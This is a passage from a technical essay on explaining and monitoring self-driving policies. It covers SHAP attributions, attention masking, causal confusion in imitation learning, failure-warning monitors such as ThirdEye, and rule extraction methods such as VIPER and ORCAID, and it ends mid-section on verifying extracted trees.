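Driving policies are easiest to explain when their input is a short list of state variables. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Cui and colleagues applied SHAP to a car-following policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy receives five numbers: the gap to the car ahead and two velocity components for each car. It chooses between slowing down, keeping its speed and speeding up, and is rewarded for driving fast, keeping a safe distance and not colliding. Cui and colleagues used SHAP to measure how each number influenced the choice and to shorten the list of inputs. Five features have only 32 subsets, so an engineer can compute their Shapley values exactly.

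*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes applying SHAP to a policy by treating the policy as the model, the state as its input and the action as its output. But SHAP explains numerical outputs, so it can't be applied directly to an action such as "slow down". Many policies that choose among such actions estimate the total future reward of each one and take the action with the highest estimate, so an engineer could use SHAP to explain one of those estimates.

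Suppose the gap is 20 m and closing at 5 m/s, and the baseline is a 50 m gap with no closing speed. The made-up estimates below show the effect of setting each variable to its current or baseline value.

| Variables at their present value | Slow down | Keep speed | Advantage of slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| Gap only | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Closing speed only | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Both | 3 | 1 | 2 |

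For the estimate in the "slow down" column, the Shapley values are −1 for the gap and −2 for the closing speed. Both are negative, although the car slows down because of these two variables. The scores are correct, since a short gap and a high closing speed worsen the expected outcome whatever the car does, but they don't explain the choice. For the last column, each variable gets +2.5, and the two scores add up to the change from −3 to 2. These scores explain why the car slows down rather than keeping its speed. The engineer would have to repeat the calculation to compare slowing down with speeding up.

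*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) separates three things an engineer might explain: the agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and the agent's prediction of the outcome. The estimates in the table are predictions. In the paper's example, a self-driving car turns right at a junction although another route is equally short. Whatever caused the turn explains the car's behaviour but may not affect its arrival time.

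None of these scores shows which part of the reward taught the policy to respond to the gap. Cui and colleagues' car may slow down at short gaps because of the reward for distance or the penalty for collisions. An engineer could find out by retraining the policy without one of these terms.

### Averaging over a whole drive

According to the survey, researchers usually compute SHAP values for every state in one or more episodes to find which features matter to the policy overall. *ReShap* (2026) does this for the states the trained policy visits, then fits simpler models to the policy. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) lists an earlier study in which Liessner and colleagues used SHAP to find the important inputs of a learned speed controller.

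Averaging attributions over visited states can hide the variable that a policy controls most carefully. If a car always keeps its gap to the vehicle ahead between 29 and 31 m, the gap is never far from its average, so its SHAP values are small in every state. The policy may still brake hard at a gap of 10 m, and it may hold the gap steady because it responds strongly to small changes. An engineer who dropped the gap from the inputs because of its low average score would remove the variable the car most needs. Adding states from emergency braking tests would correct the ranking.

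Averaging attributions over a whole manoeuvre can also hide which features matter at each stage. *On Trustworthy Decision-Making Process of Human Drivers* (2022) computed SHAP values separately at the start, middle and end of the decision process in 796 merging manoeuvres. Its model predicts what human drivers do, but the same division would suit a car's lane-change policy. For example, the gap in the next lane might determine when the car starts to merge, while the speed of the car behind might determine whether it completes the merge.

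### Masking what a steering network attends to

A policy that steers from camera images has no list of named variables to score. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, used attention to find candidate regions and then masked each one to see whether it affected the steering. Their network divides the image into 10 × 20 locations and gives each an attention weight. It then predicts how sharply the car should turn. The test of its attention has four steps:

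1. Enlarge the attention map to the size of the image and draw 500 random points, more of them where attention is high.
2. Group nearby points into clusters, over several consecutive frames.
3. Draw an outline around each cluster, set all the pixels inside it to zero, and run the network again.
4. Keep the cluster on the map if masking it affected the prediction, and delete it otherwise.

On recorded drives from the company Comma.ai, 62% of the attended regions failed this test, and on a smaller set of motorway drives 58% did. So most of the regions an ordinary attention map would have shown a passenger had no effect on the steering. Kim and Canny compare attention to peripheral vision. The network attends to bushes where road signs often stand, and later layers determine that there is no sign, so attending to regions that don't affect the steering isn't necessarily a fault. Steering was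 about as accurate with attention as without it. On the Comma.ai test drives, the average error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention and 2.54 degrees without it.

Like any test that removes one feature at a time, this one misses redundant cues. If the network can steer by either lane marking, both disappear from the map, so some of the 62% may be useful. The masks also turn regions black, so the test could miss dark features such as a shadow or a fresh strip of tarmac. Kim and Canny describe the criterion both as an effect on the network's output and as a loss of accuracy. These can differ, because masking a misleading shadow would change the steering and make it more accurate.

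People still have to interpret the regions on an attribution map, for example when a traffic light overlaps a building. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution*, trained an image generator that represents a street scene as a set of ellipses, each with a position, size and appearance. They labelled the ellipses with names such as "traffic light" and "car". Their method follows gradients from the driving decision back through the image to the ellipses, so it assigns scores to named parts of the scene.

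The method belongs to the same family as Integrated Gradients but takes a different path from the baseline to the input. Shi and colleagues state that the choice of path should ideally make no difference, and they attribute its effect to approximation errors. The path does not affect the total attribution, but it can change how that total is divided among the features. For the earlier detector that relies on the weaker of two cues, a path that raises the wheel before the rider's outline gives all the credit to the outline instead of the wheel. The explanation also depends on the generator, which may leave a distant cyclist out of the ellipses.

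### Braking for the brake light

Kim and Canny call an attended region spurious if it has no effect on the steering. But a region can have an effect and still be the wrong thing to rely on. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network can imitate the driver by braking when the light is on. When the network drives the car itself, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't brake for pedestrians. An identical network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and drives well.

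*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses the mistake with two probabilities for the human driver:

$$P(\text{brake}\mid\text{light on})\approx 1,\qquad P(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))=P(\text{brake})\ll 1$$

Imitation learning fits how often the driver was braking when the brake light was on, but driving safely depends on how often the driver would brake if someone switched the light on by hand. Switching it on by hand would not make the driver brake more often than usual.

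A faithful saliency map for this network would highlight the dashboard light, and covering the light would stop the network from braking, so an engineer would see the fault immediately. The fault would be much harder to see if the by-product were also a legitimate input, such as the car's recent speed. Drivers who are slowing down usually keep slowing down, so a network that receives recent speed can imitate them by continuing whatever the car was doing. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) addresses the resulting "inertia problem", in which a car that has stopped may fail to start again. A high attribution score for speed wouldn't reveal this problem, because any good policy uses speed when it brakes.

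De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which compared two driving networks that differed only in whether they received the car's past positions:

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on recorded driving (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
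| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with more information predicted recorded driving more accurately but drove worse. Because the collision counts varied widely, that row alone would be weak evidence, but de Haan and colleagues found the same reversal in simpler tasks when they added the previous action to the input. In the video game Pong, the extra information improved the match with held-out expert actions but lowered the score in play. An open-loop test can therefore favour the policy with the fault.

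Their remedy resembles a removal-based attribution method, but it measures how removing inputs affects driving performance. They train one network to act with any subset of its inputs by hiding random inputs during training and indicating which ones are missing. Hiding an input later therefore doesn't produce an unfamiliar scene. They then let the network drive with different subsets and fit a linear model that predicts the reward from which inputs were used. A negative coefficient for the brake light would mean that the car drives better when the network doesn't use that input. If expert drivers are available, the researchers can instead ask them what they would do in selected states.

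*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* argues that this approach's complexity grows exponentially with the number of features. The linear fit avoids trying every subset but assumes that each input helps or harms separately. The approach also needs each input to correspond to a separate thing in the world, and pixels don't. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses eye tracking to train the network to represent the parts of the image the human driver looked at. That would discourage the network from using a dashboard light but not the car's own speed, which a driver can sense without looking at anything specific.

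### Attributing a whole trajectory

Many current end-to-end planners take images from six cameras and return a path with several future positions, rather than a single steering angle. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, turn the path into one number by measuring how far it moves when the planner can't see parts of the images. They divide all six images into small regions of similar colour and search for a set of regions S that meets two conditions. The planner should return nearly the same path if it sees only S (sufficiency), and a very different path if it sees everything except S (necessity). The combined score is

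$$F(S)=-\lambda_{\text{suf}}\lVert\hat y(S)-\hat y\rVert+\lambda_{\text{nec}}\lVert\hat y(V\setminus S)-\hat y\rVert$$

where V is the set of all regions, ŷ the original path, ŷ(S) the path when only S is visible, and the two λs are weights. These made-up examples use a weight of 1 for both:

| Set of regions | Path moves if only these remain | Path moves if these are hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
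| Cyclist and the lane ahead | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| One of two lane markings | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Patches scattered over the image | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |

The lane marking alone is nearly sufficient for the planner's output, but it isn't necessary, because the planner can use the other marking instead. Hiding the scattered patches disturbs the planner regardless of what they contained, so the effect of hiding them reveals little about the scene.

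Finding the best set exactly would take too long. A greedy search adds one region at a time, always the one that raises the score most, and that increase becomes the region's attribution. Yang and colleagues speed this up in two stages:

1. Merge neighbouring regions into groups and rank the groups by greedy search.
2. Within each group, rank the individual regions, counting all the regions in higher-ranked groups as already selected.

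An ordinary greedy ranking of 300 regions evaluates 45,150 sets. Dividing the regions into 30 groups of ten reduces this to 2,115, with 465 in the first stage and 1,650 in the second. The reduction was smaller in actual tests, about a factor of four to five compared with EAGLE, a slower search that does not group regions.

Each region's score depends on which regions the search selected before it. If two lane markings are interchangeable, the one the search picks first may get most of the credit, whereas Shapley values would divide it equally. The distance between paths also combines steering and speed, so a region that makes the car brake can get the same score as one that makes it swerve. An engineer who wants to know why the car braked should measure only the change in speed along the path.

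Yang and colleagues tested the maps on 1,000 recorded nuScenes samples with the planners BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD. In deletion tests, their method scored between 0.11 and 0.21 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 to 0.42 for the random masks of RISE and 0.08 to 0.15 for EAGLE. In UniAD's insertion test, it scored 0.776, closer to RISE's 0.735 than to EAGLE's 0.876, although they conclude that it comes much closer to EAGLE than to RISE on every measure. Their method and EAGLE both search directly for regions that change the path when hidden or restored, which is the effect these tests measure.

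### Predicting collisions from the shape of a map

Yang and colleagues then asked whether the maps could identify dangerous plans. Their hypothesis was that a planner is at greater risk if it relies on very little of what it sees, because glare or an obstruction could then remove its evidence. They reduced each map to three statistics:

- **Entropy** measures how widely the scores are spread over all six images. It is 0 if one pixel has the whole score, and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 if four pixels share it equally.
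- **Spatial variance** measures how far the scores lie from their centre within each image.
- **The Gini coefficient** measures how unevenly the cameras share the total. It is 0 if all six have equal shares and 0.83 if one camera has everything.

A plan counted as a collision if the car's planned position overlapped a labelled obstacle at any time step. Yang and colleagues fitted a model that predicts collisions from the three statistics and measured its AUROC, the chance that a random plan with a collision gets a higher risk score than a random plan without one. Guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, they fitted another model to three features of the scene's layout: the number of visible objects, their spread within each image and their distribution over the cameras.

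| | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene layout only | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Attribution statistics | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Same statistics from RISE maps | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Best single attribution statistic | 0.72 (entropy) | 0.69 (entropy) | 0.72 (spatial variance) |

The AUROC stayed between 0.76 and 0.78 when Yang and colleagues fitted the model on 80% of the scenes and tested it on the rest, so overfitting doesn't explain the result. The maps clearly carry some information about collisions. They are less informative about the size of an error, since the rank correlation with the distance between planned and recorded paths was only about 0.30. When Yang and colleagues flagged the riskiest 10% of plans in unseen scenes, only about four in ten were among the worst 10% by this distance, though that is four times the rate expected by chance.

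The scene-layout model is a weak baseline. An appendix adds ten more controls, including the car's speed and the number of approaching vehicles. Together they reach an AUROC of 0.70 for BridgeAD and 0.69 for UniAD, much closer to the attribution statistics. For GenAD, the ten controls reach only 0.48, although the car's speed alone reaches 0.65. A fitted combination should rarely do worse than one of its inputs, so the GenAD comparison probably makes attribution look better than it is. None of the controls covers darkness or rain, which could affect both the maps and the planners.

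The car's speed alone predicted UniAD's path error better than the attribution map did, with a correlation of 0.40. One reason is that the same timing error produces a larger distance error at higher speed. UniAD may also rely on speed as an input, which a map over camera pixels cannot show. Adding the attribution statistics to all ten controls raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.48, so the map does add some information beyond speed.

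The statistics may not be detecting over-reliance. The statistic that predicts best differs between planners, and Yang and colleagues align the published values so that higher always means riskier. The figures therefore don't show whether narrow attribution maps were the dangerous ones, as the hypothesis requires. A warning system would have to be refitted for a new planner, using examples of that planner's collisions.

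The method is too slow to use on the road. One map took 174 seconds for GenAD and 1,270 seconds for UniAD. Yang and colleagues propose using the method for audits before deployment and suggest gradient methods as a faster alternative. They also warn against treating an AUROC of 0.77 as proof of safety, because it describes a whole collection of scenes and does not guarantee that any single plan is safe.

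### ThirdEye

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a second network to predict a steering network's error from its saliency maps. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) predicts failures while a simulated car is driving, and it needs no examples of failure because it learns only what normal maps look like. Yang and colleagues criticise ThirdEye because attention isn't necessarily faithful, but its "attention maps" are SmoothGrad gradients rather than attention weights.

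ThirdEye reduces each map to a single score, which is either the map's average value, the change in that average since the previous frame, or the error of a network that compresses the map and then tries to reconstruct it. It raises an alarm when the highest score in a short window exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that about 5% of windows in normal driving would trigger an alarm. They tested it on NVIDIA's DAVE-2 steering network in a driving simulator, using 349 failures caused by bad weather, darkness or deliberate damage to the network.

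The version based on change predicted 99% of failures on average, and 98% three seconds ahead. SelfOracle, which looks for unfamiliar camera images without using the steering network, predicted 86%. But only 44% of ThirdEye's alarms were correct, even in a test with many failures. With one-second windows, a 5% false alarm rate means 180 false alarms in an hour of normal driving. A safety driver who hears a false alarm every 20 seconds will soon ignore all alarms, so false alarms are more than the annoyance Stocco and colleagues consider them to be.

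In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) retested ThirdEye, which two of them had helped develop, and compared it with deep ensembles. A deep ensemble is several copies of a network trained from different random starting weights. If the copies disagree about the steering angle, the car is probably in an unfamiliar situation.

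| Method | Correct alarms | Failures predicted |
|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, 2022 test | 44% | 99% |
| SelfOracle, 2022 test | 31% | 86% |
| ThirdEye, 2024 test | 24% | 88% |
| SelfOracle, 2024 test | 60% | 79% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks, 2024 test | 78% | 94% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks, 2024 test | 96% | 94% |

The later test differed from the earlier one in that it had 265 failures, adjusted the windows to each simulation's frame rate and used the best threshold for each method. Even so, ThirdEye lost most of its advantage over SelfOracle and did clearly worse than a small ensemble. The ensemble took 2.5 milliseconds per image, and Grewal and colleagues report that ThirdEye was 105 times slower than the ensembles. An ensemble is the better choice for failure warnings in this simulated car, although it gives no reason for the warning.

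### Warning without explaining

ThirdEye's formula for change shows that a warning can be useful without explaining much. As published, the formula adds up the signed differences between two maps, so increases in some places cancel decreases in others. If the highlighting moved from the lane markings to the trees without changing in total, the score would be zero. The formula responds to changes in a map's overall strength, and a steering network's gradients may change in strength before a failure for many reasons.

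Even a map that doesn't depend on the network could predict failures. Fog removes edges from an image, so the output of a simple edge detector changes in the same conditions where a steering network is likely to fail. The entropy of that output could have a respectable AUROC without containing any information about how the car steers. Computing the three statistics of Yang and colleagues from an edge map, or from a planner with random weights, would show how much of their signal comes from the images alone.

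Yang and colleagues say the weaker results with RISE are consistent with its lower faithfulness. But RISE predicted collisions best for GenAD, the planner on which its insertion score was lowest. They didn't compute the statistics from EAGLE's more faithful maps, so there is little evidence that a more faithful map gives a better warning of collisions.

A monitor can also miss a fault when the attribution map is faithful. The network that relies on the dashboard light would produce the same sharp highlight on the light in every recording of a driver braking. A monitor trained on map statistics from those recordings would classify the highlight as normal, although an engineer who recognised the light could identify the fault from the map.

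Closed-loop tests could check both uses. The nuScenes experiments were open-loop, so a slight correction or another driver's reaction might have prevented some of the "collisions". The failures in ThirdEye's experiment happened in closed loop, but the experiment counted alarms without letting the car act on them. A fuller test would slow the car after an alarm and measure how many crashes this prevents and how many needless stops it causes.

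To test an explanation, an engineer can rerun a simulated drive from several seconds before the car brakes, changing only the highlighted object. If the map highlights a van and the car no longer slows down for a cyclist once the van is removed, the map was right that the van affected the braking. The planner is dangerous because it fails to slow down for the cyclist when the van is absent.

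## Rules and decision trees extracted from driving policies

A rule such as "if the gap is under 20 m and the closing speed is over 3 m/s, brake" gives the distance at which the car would start to brake, which an attribution map for one braking event does not show. Extracted rules often take the form of a decision tree, which tests one condition at a time, follows the branch for the result, and ends at a leaf that holds an action. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is one rule.

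*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) classifies rule extraction as a symbolic explanation and saliency maps as a visual one. Because rules are symbolic, an engineer can apply them to a scene that has never occurred, and a program can search them for scenes in which the car would act dangerously. The results apply to the network only to the extent that the rules match its behavior.

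### Rules from outputs and rules from hidden units

The simplest extraction methods are model-agnostic. They run the network on many states, record its actions, and fit rules to the pairs as if they were ordinary training data. Other methods also read the hidden units, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen introduced one of these, DeepRED, in 2016. It works backwards through the network:

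1. Fit a tree that predicts the output from the last hidden layer. This might give "if unit 7 is above 0.4 and unit 9 is below 0.1, brake".
2. For each condition, such as "unit 7 is above 0.4", fit a tree that predicts from the layer before whether the condition holds.
3. Repeat until all the conditions refer to the input, such as the gap.
4. Substitute the rules into each other and delete contradictory or redundant conditions.

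The substitution can produce a huge number of rules. Suppose a network has two hidden layers, the top rule has two conditions, and each condition expands into three alternative rules with two conditions each. The first substitution gives 3² = 9 rules with four conditions each. The second gives 9 × 3⁴ = 729 rules with eight conditions each, before any are deleted.

ECLAIRE, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik introduced in 2021, avoids this chain. For each hidden layer, it fits rules that use that layer's activations to predict the network's output, then rewrites the rules' conditions directly in terms of the input. It then pools the rules from all the layers.

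Rules extracted by reading the hidden units are still approximate, because every step fits rules to a sample of states. Reading the units also requires access to the network's parameters. The driving and control studies described below fit their rules to the network's actions, and some also use its estimates of future reward.

### Anchors

DeepRED and ECLAIRE produce global rules, which cover every input. Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published two years after LIME, produces a local rule for one decision. An anchor is a set of conditions that hold in the current scene and almost settle the model's output, whatever values the other features take. Two numbers describe its quality:

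- **Precision** is the share of altered scenes meeting the conditions in which the model still gives the same output.
- **Coverage** is the share of all scenes that meet the conditions.

Suppose a planner brakes at a gap of 12 m and a closing speed of 6 m/s, on a wet road with a cyclist on the pavement. The rule "gap under 15 m" might have a precision of 0.80 and a coverage of 0.10. Adding "closing speed over 4 m/s" might raise the precision to 0.97 and lower the coverage to 0.02. The search for a rule starts with no conditions and adds one at a time, sampling altered scenes to estimate precision, until the precision almost certainly exceeds a threshold such as 0.95. Among the rules that pass, it picks the one with the highest coverage.

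An anchor specifies the scenes it applies to, whereas LIME fits a local surrogate and gives scores with no stated range. But an anchor's precision, like Shapley values, depends on how the engineer generates the altered scenes. The exceptions also matter even when they are rare, because with a precision of 0.97, the other 3% could all be scenes with a lorry close behind.

Anchors can also be uninformative when one action is very common. If the planner keeps its speed in 96% of scenes, the empty rule "always keep speed" passes the 0.95 precision threshold with 100% coverage. The rule is a valid anchor, but it has no conditions, so it doesn't show which features of a scene led to the planner's decision.

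### VIPER

A tree that fits recorded states well may still drift into states that never occur when the network drives. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this with VIPER, which collects training states from the tree's own runs:

1. Run the current tree and record the states it reaches. In the first round, run the network instead.
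2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add the labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training sample from all of them, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly.
5. Fit a new tree to the sample and go back to step 1.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation. Running the student and labelling its states with the teacher's actions comes from an earlier imitation-learning method, DAgger. VIPER adds the weighting in step 4. If Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of total future reward after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the estimate for the network's own choice, the weight is

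$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

These made-up values show the effect for a policy that can only keep its speed or slow down:

| State | Keep speed | Slow down | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 9.2 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| Cyclist 15 m ahead | −40 | 8 | 48 |

The state with the cyclist is 240 times as likely to enter the training sample, so the training algorithm uses the tree's limited number of splits to get that decision right.

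Bastani and colleagues construct a task with T steps to show that choosing the student policy that disagrees least often with its teacher can mean choosing the worse one. One student disagrees with the teacher in only about 1/T of its steps, but the mistake is decisive and it earns no reward. Another disagrees in a constant share of its steps, however long the task is, and earns almost the full reward of T.

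The importance of a disagreement between student and teacher depends on how much reward is lost. Bastani and colleagues prove that the reward a student loses over a run equals the expected sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the states it visits, where a is the student's action. VIPER can't use this loss directly, because a tree's actions are unknown until it has been trained, so it uses the loss from the worst action instead.

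This substitute can fail when one action is terrible in every state. If the policy in the table could also steer off the road, with a value of −40 in both states, the weights would become 49.2 and 48, and the cyclist would no longer get more weight than the empty road. Driving policies often have such an action, so an engineer using VIPER should check whether emergencies still get larger weights.

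When a policy gives only a probability for each action and no value estimates, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability as the value. A state where the network gives its two actions probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 then has a weight of 3.9, while one with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has a weight of 0.2. The weight measures how much more probable the network makes one action than the other, so it is a poor guide to how bad a mistake would be if the network gives the actions similar probabilities in an emergency.

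Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the video game Pong, a simplified version of Pong, and balancing a pole on a cart, but not on driving. Trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes achieved perfect scores and were about a tenth the size of the trees from DAgger. The theoretical guarantee applies only to an idealised version of the method, because no known procedure for fitting trees meets the guarantee's assumptions.

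Even a tree of several hundred nodes is hard to read. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, observe that extracted trees often remain too large for people to understand reliably. They simplify a tree one edit at a time, run the edited policy, and keep the edit only if a statistical test shows that the policy performs about as well as before. An edit that passes may still change which action the tree takes in a particular scene.

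### Slanted splits and ORCAID

These trees are large partly because each split tests a single variable. Suppose a network brakes whenever the gap is shorter than the distance the car covers in two seconds. As speed rises from 10 to 30 m/s, the threshold rises from 20 to 60 m. A tree that divides the speeds into four equal bands and uses one gap threshold in each is off by up to 5 m. Reducing the error to 1 m takes 20 bands and 39 splits. A slanted split, which tests a weighted sum of variables, can express the rule in one condition, gap − 2 × speed < 0.

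Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, extract rules with slanted splits from policies whose actions are continuous, such as a braking strength. VIPER handles only a fixed list of actions. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the network, group the states it visits into clusters, and generate new states by adding random noise to the cluster centres. Record the network's action for each one.
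2. Search for the slanted split that lets two linear formulas, one on each side, reproduce the actions with the smallest squared error. Repeat within each part until the error is low enough or the tree reaches its maximum depth.
3. In each leaf, drop variables that contribute little to the formula.
4. Merge neighbouring leaves if one formula fits both with an error below a set limit, or with an error at most 5% higher in each.
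5. Run the resulting rules, collect states where they differ clearly from the network, and refit.

Each leaf then contains a small controller instead of a fixed action. For example, a leaf might set the braking to 0.6 times the closing speed, so the car brakes harder when it approaches faster.

Clustering prevents the most common states from dominating the fit, and the added noise covers states near the usual route. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 on variables scaled from 0 to 1. For a gap scaled from 0 to 100 m, that would be 15 m, enough to place a cyclist inside another vehicle. An engineer applying ORCAID to driving would have to choose the noise more carefully.

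Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine control tasks, including balancing pendulums and moving simulated robots. None involved driving in traffic, and the closest in name, Mountain Car, is a toy problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. ORCAID reduced the Mountain Car policy to two rules that achieved the same return as the network. These rules contain three slanted conditions joined by "and" or "or" and have a measured size of 16 terms, so even a small set of rules may still be too complex for a person to apply in their head.

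Across the nine tasks, they compared ORCAID with ordinary decision trees and two other rule learners, Cubist and RuleFit:

| Measure | Result for ORCAID |
|---|---|
| Fidelity (squared error against the network's actions) | Lowest overall, with Cubist closest |
| Return, relative to the network's | Equal to or above the others, except that Cubist did slightly better on one task |
| Size | Usually smaller than the trees, and always smaller than Cubist's models |

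On the simulated running robot task, Cubist did better than ORCAID, but the difference was within the margin of error. Ordinary trees and RuleFit sometimes achieved less than 75% of the network's return. The ordinary trees resembled VIPER's but lacked its weighting, so the experiment does not show how ORCAID compares with VIPER.

The largest task had 17 state variables, whereas a planner that receives the two-dimensional position and velocity of 30 road users has 120. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues expect that larger problems may require reducing the number of variables first. They assessed readability by having six language models grade the rules, and left testing with people for later work.

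Their most practical result is a way to find faults in a policy. They mirrored extracted rules, so that a rule for leaning left became one for leaning right, and used the mirrored rules to override the network. In some tasks this raised the return by a few per cent, which exposed a weakness in the original policy. The same test could reveal a driving policy that reacts to cars on its left but not on its right. An engineer would have to allow for real asymmetries, such as a rule against overtaking on one side.

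### Two rules for changing lanes

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023) extracted rules from a driving policy in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*. Their network drives on a simulated highway and chooses between steering left, steering right, speeding up, slowing down and doing nothing. Its input is images of the road from above, so they first trained a smaller student network to imitate it from 24 numbers, including the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles.

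They then searched for counterfactuals, the smallest changes to a scene that make the student choose a different action. For instance, moving the car ahead closer might change "speed up" to "steer left". They converted each altered scene into three times to collision, the gap to a vehicle divided by the closing speed, for the vehicles to the left, ahead and to the right. Finally, they fitted a decision tree to these times and the corresponding actions, and published two of its rules:

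| | Left | Ahead | Right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | under 7.34 | under 5.96 | under 9.64 | Steer right |
| Rule 2 | under 10.48 | under 4.23 | under 3.5 | Steer left |

If the times are 5 seconds on the left, 3 ahead and 2 on the right, both rules apply, and they prescribe opposite actions. Samadi and colleagues do not say which takes priority. The overlap is also large. If all combinations of times below the thresholds were equally common, Rule 1 would also apply in 70% of the cases that Rule 2 covers.

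Complete paths through a single decision tree can't overlap like this, because any two paths separate at a split where one requires a value below a threshold and the other a value above it. The published rules contain only upper limits, so at least one of them must be missing a condition. Samadi and colleagues acknowledge "a considerable level of simplification" but do not describe what they left out.

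Putting the rules in order would not fix them. If Rule 1 comes first, the car in the example steers right, towards a vehicle two seconds away, although the one on the left is five seconds away. Putting Rule 2 first works better there, but if the times are one second on the left, three ahead and three on the right, both rules apply again and Rule 2 steers the car left, towards the vehicle one second away. A sensible driver would compare the times on the two sides, which these fixed thresholds can't do but a slanted split can.

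Rule 1 is also odd because it steers right only if a vehicle on the right has a time to collision below 9.64 seconds, so it does not apply when the right lane is empty. Other leaves of the tree may cover empty lanes, but a reader who saw only the two rules could not know that. Time to collision also does not reveal the danger from a vehicle right alongside at the same speed. The closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite, even though the car would hit that vehicle by changing lanes.

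Samadi and colleagues fit their tree to counterfactual scenes, which lie close to the policy's decision boundaries by construction. They argue that a driving policy may spend little time near those boundaries, so rules fitted to ordinary driving place the thresholds badly. In one scene, the counterfactuals showed that a network trained by one method would change lanes with more time to spare than two other networks would, which is a useful comparison for an engineer. But a tree fitted only to such scenes has little data on the ordinary driving between the boundaries.

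Each stage from the original network to the rules can also add errors. On the highway, the student earned between 99% and 102% of the original network's reward, depending on the training objective. In 97% of the altered scenes, the original network changed to the same action as the student. These figures support the first two stages. Samadi and colleagues report no fidelity for the final tree, so it is unknown how often the two rules match the network's actions.

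### Measuring fidelity

For a policy with a fixed list of actions, fidelity is the share of states in which the surrogate and the network choose the same one:

$$F_D=P_{s\sim D}\bigl[\hat\pi(s)=\pi(s)\bigr]$$

Here π is the network, π̂ is the surrogate, and D is the set of test states. For continuous actions, researchers usually report the average squared difference instead. Either figure means little without a description of D.

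A tree with 99% fidelity can still disagree with the network often, because a car makes many decisions. If it makes ten a second, each with an independent 1% chance of disagreement, the first disagreement comes after ten seconds on average. The probability that the tree matches the network for a full minute, or 600 decisions, is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, about 0.24%. Raising that probability to 99% would require a fidelity of about 99.998%.

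Real disagreements are correlated over time because consecutive states are similar. Suppose they come in runs of six, with the same overall rate of 1%. Each minute then contains about one run on average, and roughly 37% of minutes contain none. Many disagreements may be harmless, such as braking half a second earlier. An engineer therefore needs to know how long disagreements last and how harmful they are, as well as how often they occur.

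Average fidelity can also hide the worst errors. If emergencies make up 0.1% of states, a tree that is wrong in every emergency and right everywhere else has 99.9% fidelity. Weighting states by the VIPER weights from the earlier table, 48 for an emergency and 0.2 for any other state, lowers its fidelity to 81%.

The direct solution is to test emergencies separately, but this requires many of them. To show with 95% confidence that the tree disagrees with the policy in fewer than 1% of emergencies, an engineer needs about 300 independent emergencies with no disagreements. If emergencies make up 0.1% of states, a random sample would need about 300,000 states to include that many. Simulated emergencies are quicker to collect, but the result then depends on how realistic they are.

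The right test states also depend on the tree's purpose. An engineer who wants to explain what the network did should use states from the network's drives. If the tree will drive the car, the states it reaches matter more. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that a lower error against the network did not always lead to a higher return.

A student policy can also achieve a high return without high fidelity to its teacher. Two policies can reach the end of a road equally fast, one by overtaking and the other by waiting for a gap. In Samadi and colleagues' experiment, one student earned 101.6% of its teacher's reward. The difference is either noise or the result of different driving, and in both cases the reward is weak evidence of how closely the student copied the teacher. Even a surrogate that always matches a network's actions can give the wrong reason for them, for example by braking for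 cyclists when the network is braking for the vans beside them.

### What a proof about the tree covers

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a program can verify them. In their simplified Pong, a ball bounces around the screen and the tree moves a paddle along the bottom to keep it in play. They check that the tree never loses in three steps:

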